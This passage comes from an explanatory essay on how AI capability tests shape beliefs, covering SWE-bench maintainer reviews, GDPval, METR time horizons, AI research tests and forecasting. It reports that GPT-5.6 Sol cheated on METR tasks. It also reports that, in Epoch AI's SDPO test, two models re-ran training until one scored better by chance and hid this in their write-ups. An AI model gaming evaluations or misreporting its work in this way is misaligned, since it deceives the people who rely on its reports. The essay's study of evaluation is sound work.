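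METR also included 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or were of poor quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also failed to fix the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, more of the rejections were for quality alone. GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Claude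 models.

A patch that maintainers reject for poor quality may still work, so its passing test result isn't necessarily wrong. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human fixes were final versions, often revised after reviewers' comments, whereas each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. In the models' favour, the maintainers didn't penalise patches for lacking new tests, which they would normally expect from a developer.

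METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid patches by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed them. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit because the audit concentrated on tasks that a strong model kept failing.

Newer models have a similar problem with quality. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reorganise code without changing what it does. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, passed the tests on 60–80% of these tasks. Their pass rates were about 15 to 40 points lower on a checklist, judged by a language model, that covered maintainability and leftover code. Tests are an especially weak check here because unchanged code still behaves correctly.

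### How much of the rise is real

Some of the rise in the table came from better harnesses and fairer tasks. GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite with an early harness that only retrieved files and 28.3% with a later one. Epoch AI's scores on Verified also rose significantly after it upgraded its harness in February 2026.

Verified's tasks stayed the same between August 2024 and April 2026, while the best scores rose from about a third to 93.9%. Known scoring errors are much too small to explain the rise. Models' memory of the fixes may explain more of it, but nobody has measured the full effect. The maintainers' decisions also suggest real progress. METR estimated how long a task, measured by the time a person would need, each model could complete half the time. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this rose from 4 to 50 minutes when the tests decided what counted as success,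 and from 2 to 8 minutes when the maintainers did. METR considers the gap between the two sets of estimates reliable but the data too noisy to compare their rates of improvement.

Models have become much better at fixing bugs, but a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model can finish 60% of a project's open issues. Every task in SWE-bench began with an issue that someone had already fixed and written a test for. OpenAI's reviewers also estimated that fewer than 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

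The repaired benchmark can no longer separate the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Fable 5.1 on V2 by 0.3 percentage points, or two of 642 tasks.

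## How test design shapes beliefs about AI

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published tests of whether AI could do paid work. One test gave the impression that the best models had almost caught up with experienced professionals, and the other that the models could do almost none of the work that clients pay for.

### Two tests of paid work

The first test, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own past work. Each task requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and usually comes with files attached. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled products from a model and a human expert. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as highly as the expert's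 in 47.6% of cases.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, architectural designs and video games. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

GPT-5 took both tests. Its win rate on GDPval was 39.0%, but it completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects.

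The difference between comparing two products and accepting or rejecting one probably doesn't explain this gap. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review a sample of the GPT-5 products that had lost to an expert's, and these reviewers rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the expert's version. If the sample is typical, no more than about 18% of GPT-5's products were unfit for use, so an accept-or-reject rule would have raised its GDPval score to over 80%.

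The work itself differs more. GDPval tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and the freelance projects take about 29. The models' win rates on GDPval fell steadily as tasks got longer. A large project also has many parts that must fit together, so a client may reject all of it because of one corrupted file.

GDPval also gives the model more context than a busy manager might. Graders considered 89% of the requests well specified. To test how much this context helped, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers ran this experiment on an earlier set of tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with the 39.0%.

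A more recent test suggests that the contrast persists in newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard it sets for its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. This is one employer's standard, and a model that falls short of it could still save employees time.

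### METR's time horizon

GDPval's win rate compares a model with an expert on a fixed set of tasks. METR instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

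METR assumes that the chance of success P follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which falls as the logarithm of the human time t rises:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k is the slope, which controls how fast success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. For P to be 0.8, k × log₂(h / t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With an illustrative slope of 0.6, log₂(h / t) is about 2.3, so h / t is about 5 and the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

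The table uses the same slope for an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon varies between models. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a series of forum posts, reports GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of less than three.

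The 99% row is the least certain because it depends on the assumed curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the possibility that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The 99% horizon would then be about nine minutes instead of three. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could greatly distort them.

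A 50% horizon is easy to misread in other ways. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes task difficulty, not how long agents take, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at the horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

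### When the test runs out of hard tasks

At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

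The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and few were left. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

Cheating creates another problem. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert gives three estimates of its horizon:

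| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. A reader who sees only one of them could form a very different impression of the model depending on which one it is.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models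 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Messier work

METR's original tasks are unusually tidy. They mostly involve software and have clear instructions and an automatic scorer. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score. In the study described earlier, the maintainers' stricter standard cut Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon to about a sixth of its length.

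Like the models, the people METR times are new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and warns that a model with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. An employee who already knows the code might need only two hours for a task that takes a newcomer eight.

Horizons also depend on the field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A statement that "AI has a 12-hour horizon" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks.

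### Three tests of AI doing AI research

AI's ability to do AI research matters especially for forecasts and safety because it could speed up AI's own development. In May, the newsletter Import AI (2026) called SWE-bench a reliable proxy for coding ability. It concluded that AI had automated a major part of AI research and development, citing the benchmark's scores and the writer's observation that most people they meet at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI. What people do at work is better evidence for this than SWE-bench, whose flaws the previous section described. But coding is only one part of research. Epoch AI divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty research tasks.

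Three tests from the second half of 2026 measure larger parts of that work.

| Test | What the AI had to do | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November | Tasks from OpenAI's researchers that take a person two to four hours | Completed without help | 46% of tasks |
| Epoch AI, October | Invent a training method | Improvement achieved by a published human method | At most 15% of the improvement |
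| Kirgis and colleagues, July | Answer two unpublished research questions | Acceptance by the original authors | Neither accepted |

The percentages in the first two rows measure different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates the share of tasks that agents completed in October, up from 23% in March. A researcher had already judged each task worth doing and handed it to an agent. Researchers' choices could raise the score if they pick tasks that suit agents, or lower it if they hand over harder tasks as agents improve.

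The share also varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These results come from the same study, so the choice of tasks can matter as much as differences between studies.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI test based on SDPO, a recent training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of chip time each to find a method of their own. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules.

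Claude Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then hid or played down the repetition in their write-ups. A test that relied on the write-ups would have counted both as successes.

Newer models that probably knew about SDPO from their training data did better but still didn't match it. Neither did Claude Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the SDPO paper. A lack of ideas therefore can't be the only obstacle. But the comparison is demanding, because Owen and Bye chose SDPO after human researchers had already succeeded with it. A human researcher who set out to invent a training method with the same resources might also fail.

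In the third test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues found that agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A benchmark that checked only whether the experiments ran would have scored the same work much higher. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, argues that most evaluations of AI research cover only narrow tasks that are easy to verify. But the study covered only two projects, and the original authors may have been hard to satisfy because they had already answered the questions in their own way.

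Much of the difference between these results comes from the size of the assignment and the standard for success. Some may come from the models, since OpenAI measured its agents in October and the other two tests used older models. To separate the effect of the test design from that of the model, a tester could give one model a whole project and then the same project divided into the tasks a researcher would delegate.

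### From a horizon to a forecast

Forecasters favor METR's measure because they can extend its trend. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the best models of early 2025 had reached about 110 minutes. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 6.5 doublings beyond that. Reaching it would take just under four years if the horizon doubled every seven months, or a little over two years if it doubled every four months, which is roughly the more recent pace.

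Errors caused by the test's format can look less important in such a forecast. With the illustrative slope, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, or a delay of 9 to 16 months. Even if every horizon were a thirtieth as long on real work, the delay would be only 20 months to three years. These calculations assume that the gap between the test and real work stays constant.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it is growing. Naam compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates others derived from a general capability index and METR's chart. At 80% reliability, the estimated time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap shows how far wrong a forecaster could go by applying the chart directly to research at an AI company. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because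 the internal tasks are messier and METR itself expects horizons to vary this much between kinds of work.

Naam's evidence that the gap is growing covers only June to October, and OpenAI's other figures suggest that it may not be. If the slope is 0.6, the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours corresponds to about 1.7 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every four months, which is about as fast as METR's recent trend. With the steeper slope implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons, the horizon would have doubled every six months. Both calculations assume that the mix of tasks stayed the same, which is unlikely in a working company.

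The trend itself seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation included people's failed attempts. But if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

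Doubling an AI's time horizon doesn't mean doubling its ability, although Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

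*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. A higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but an upward-bending curve doesn't by itself show that ability is accelerating. The dispute over emergent abilities involved a similar problem with scales.

Forecasters who use the horizon have revised their expectations both down and up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Soon afterwards, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

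### Checkable and open-ended tasks

A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but people have to judge whether a research question was worth asking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has its effects.

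The way current models are trained is one reason to expect such a gap. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but it is much harder to automatically reward a good choice of research direction. Tasks that can be graded automatically are also easy to turn into benchmarks, so readers who see mostly benchmark scores learn mainly about the work that suits AI best. The rejected research projects and the useless evaluation designs fit this explanation.

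But not every impressive score overstates what AI can do. The headline about ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies and the broad conclusion of *The Illusion of Thinking* both made AI look weaker than their evidence justified.

Mathematics is the clearest example of tests that showed too little. Exam questions usually have known answers, so even a perfect score can't show whether a model could solve an open problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as described in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. OpenAI has also published new results in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

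These proofs establish what AI can achieve, but they aren't a success rate, because readers don't know how many attempts failed.

The proofs are also compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' position, since a computer can check a proof. But a checkable task can be extremely hard and require new ideas, as these proofs did. A reader who believed in the gap could therefore still have badly underestimated AI by assuming that checkable tasks are routine.

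Epoch AI's test complicates the distinction further because its goal, a higher score, was checkable in principle, but each check took an expensive training run. Chance also affected the result, so the models could raise their scores by repeating runs without finding a better method. A proof checker, by contrast, costs little to run and returns the same result every time. The important difference may be how cheaply and reliably a model can check its own work, which varies widely among tasks described as "checkable".

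### What a buyer and a safety team need to know

A company that is thinking of buying an AI system needs to know what the system will save in ordinary use. Patwardhan and colleagues show how to estimate this from a win rate. Suppose an expert lets the model try a task once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the win rate and H is the time the expert would need alone. On the GDPval tasks, R averages 109 minutes and H averages 404.

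| Model | Win rate | Speed-up if nobody reviews the work | Speed-up with review and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than an expert, but once review and repair were included, it saved only about 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. With GPT-4o, the expert would have taken longer than working alone. A model needs a win rate of about 28% to save any time, because review takes a little over a quarter as long as the task. A company whose staff can review the work in ten minutes would save much more time with the same model.

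The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that the expert starts again after every loss, when many of the losing work products were usable. But it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of the losses experts reviewed, and this makes it too optimistic. A buyer can get a better estimate by having its own staff use the system on its own tasks, with the usual incomplete instructions, and recording the total time and the errors that remain.

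A safety team needs to estimate the most a model can do. If Opus 4.6's horizon could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, a cautious safety team would plan for 66 hours, while a cautious buyer would plan for 5.3. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure is reasonable for a buyer, because the work wasn't done, but not for a safety team. A model that cheats may also be able to do the task honestly, and the cheating is itself a reason for concern.

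The choice of which models to test also matters. A buyer can ignore models that aren't for sale, but a developer may use its most capable models internally long before release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data to estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, who explains this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

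The estimate is relevant to a safety decision. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it. Lewis's objection applies too, since "twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if the points on the capability index are of equal size. METR had evidence besides the index, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to ask for the full report.
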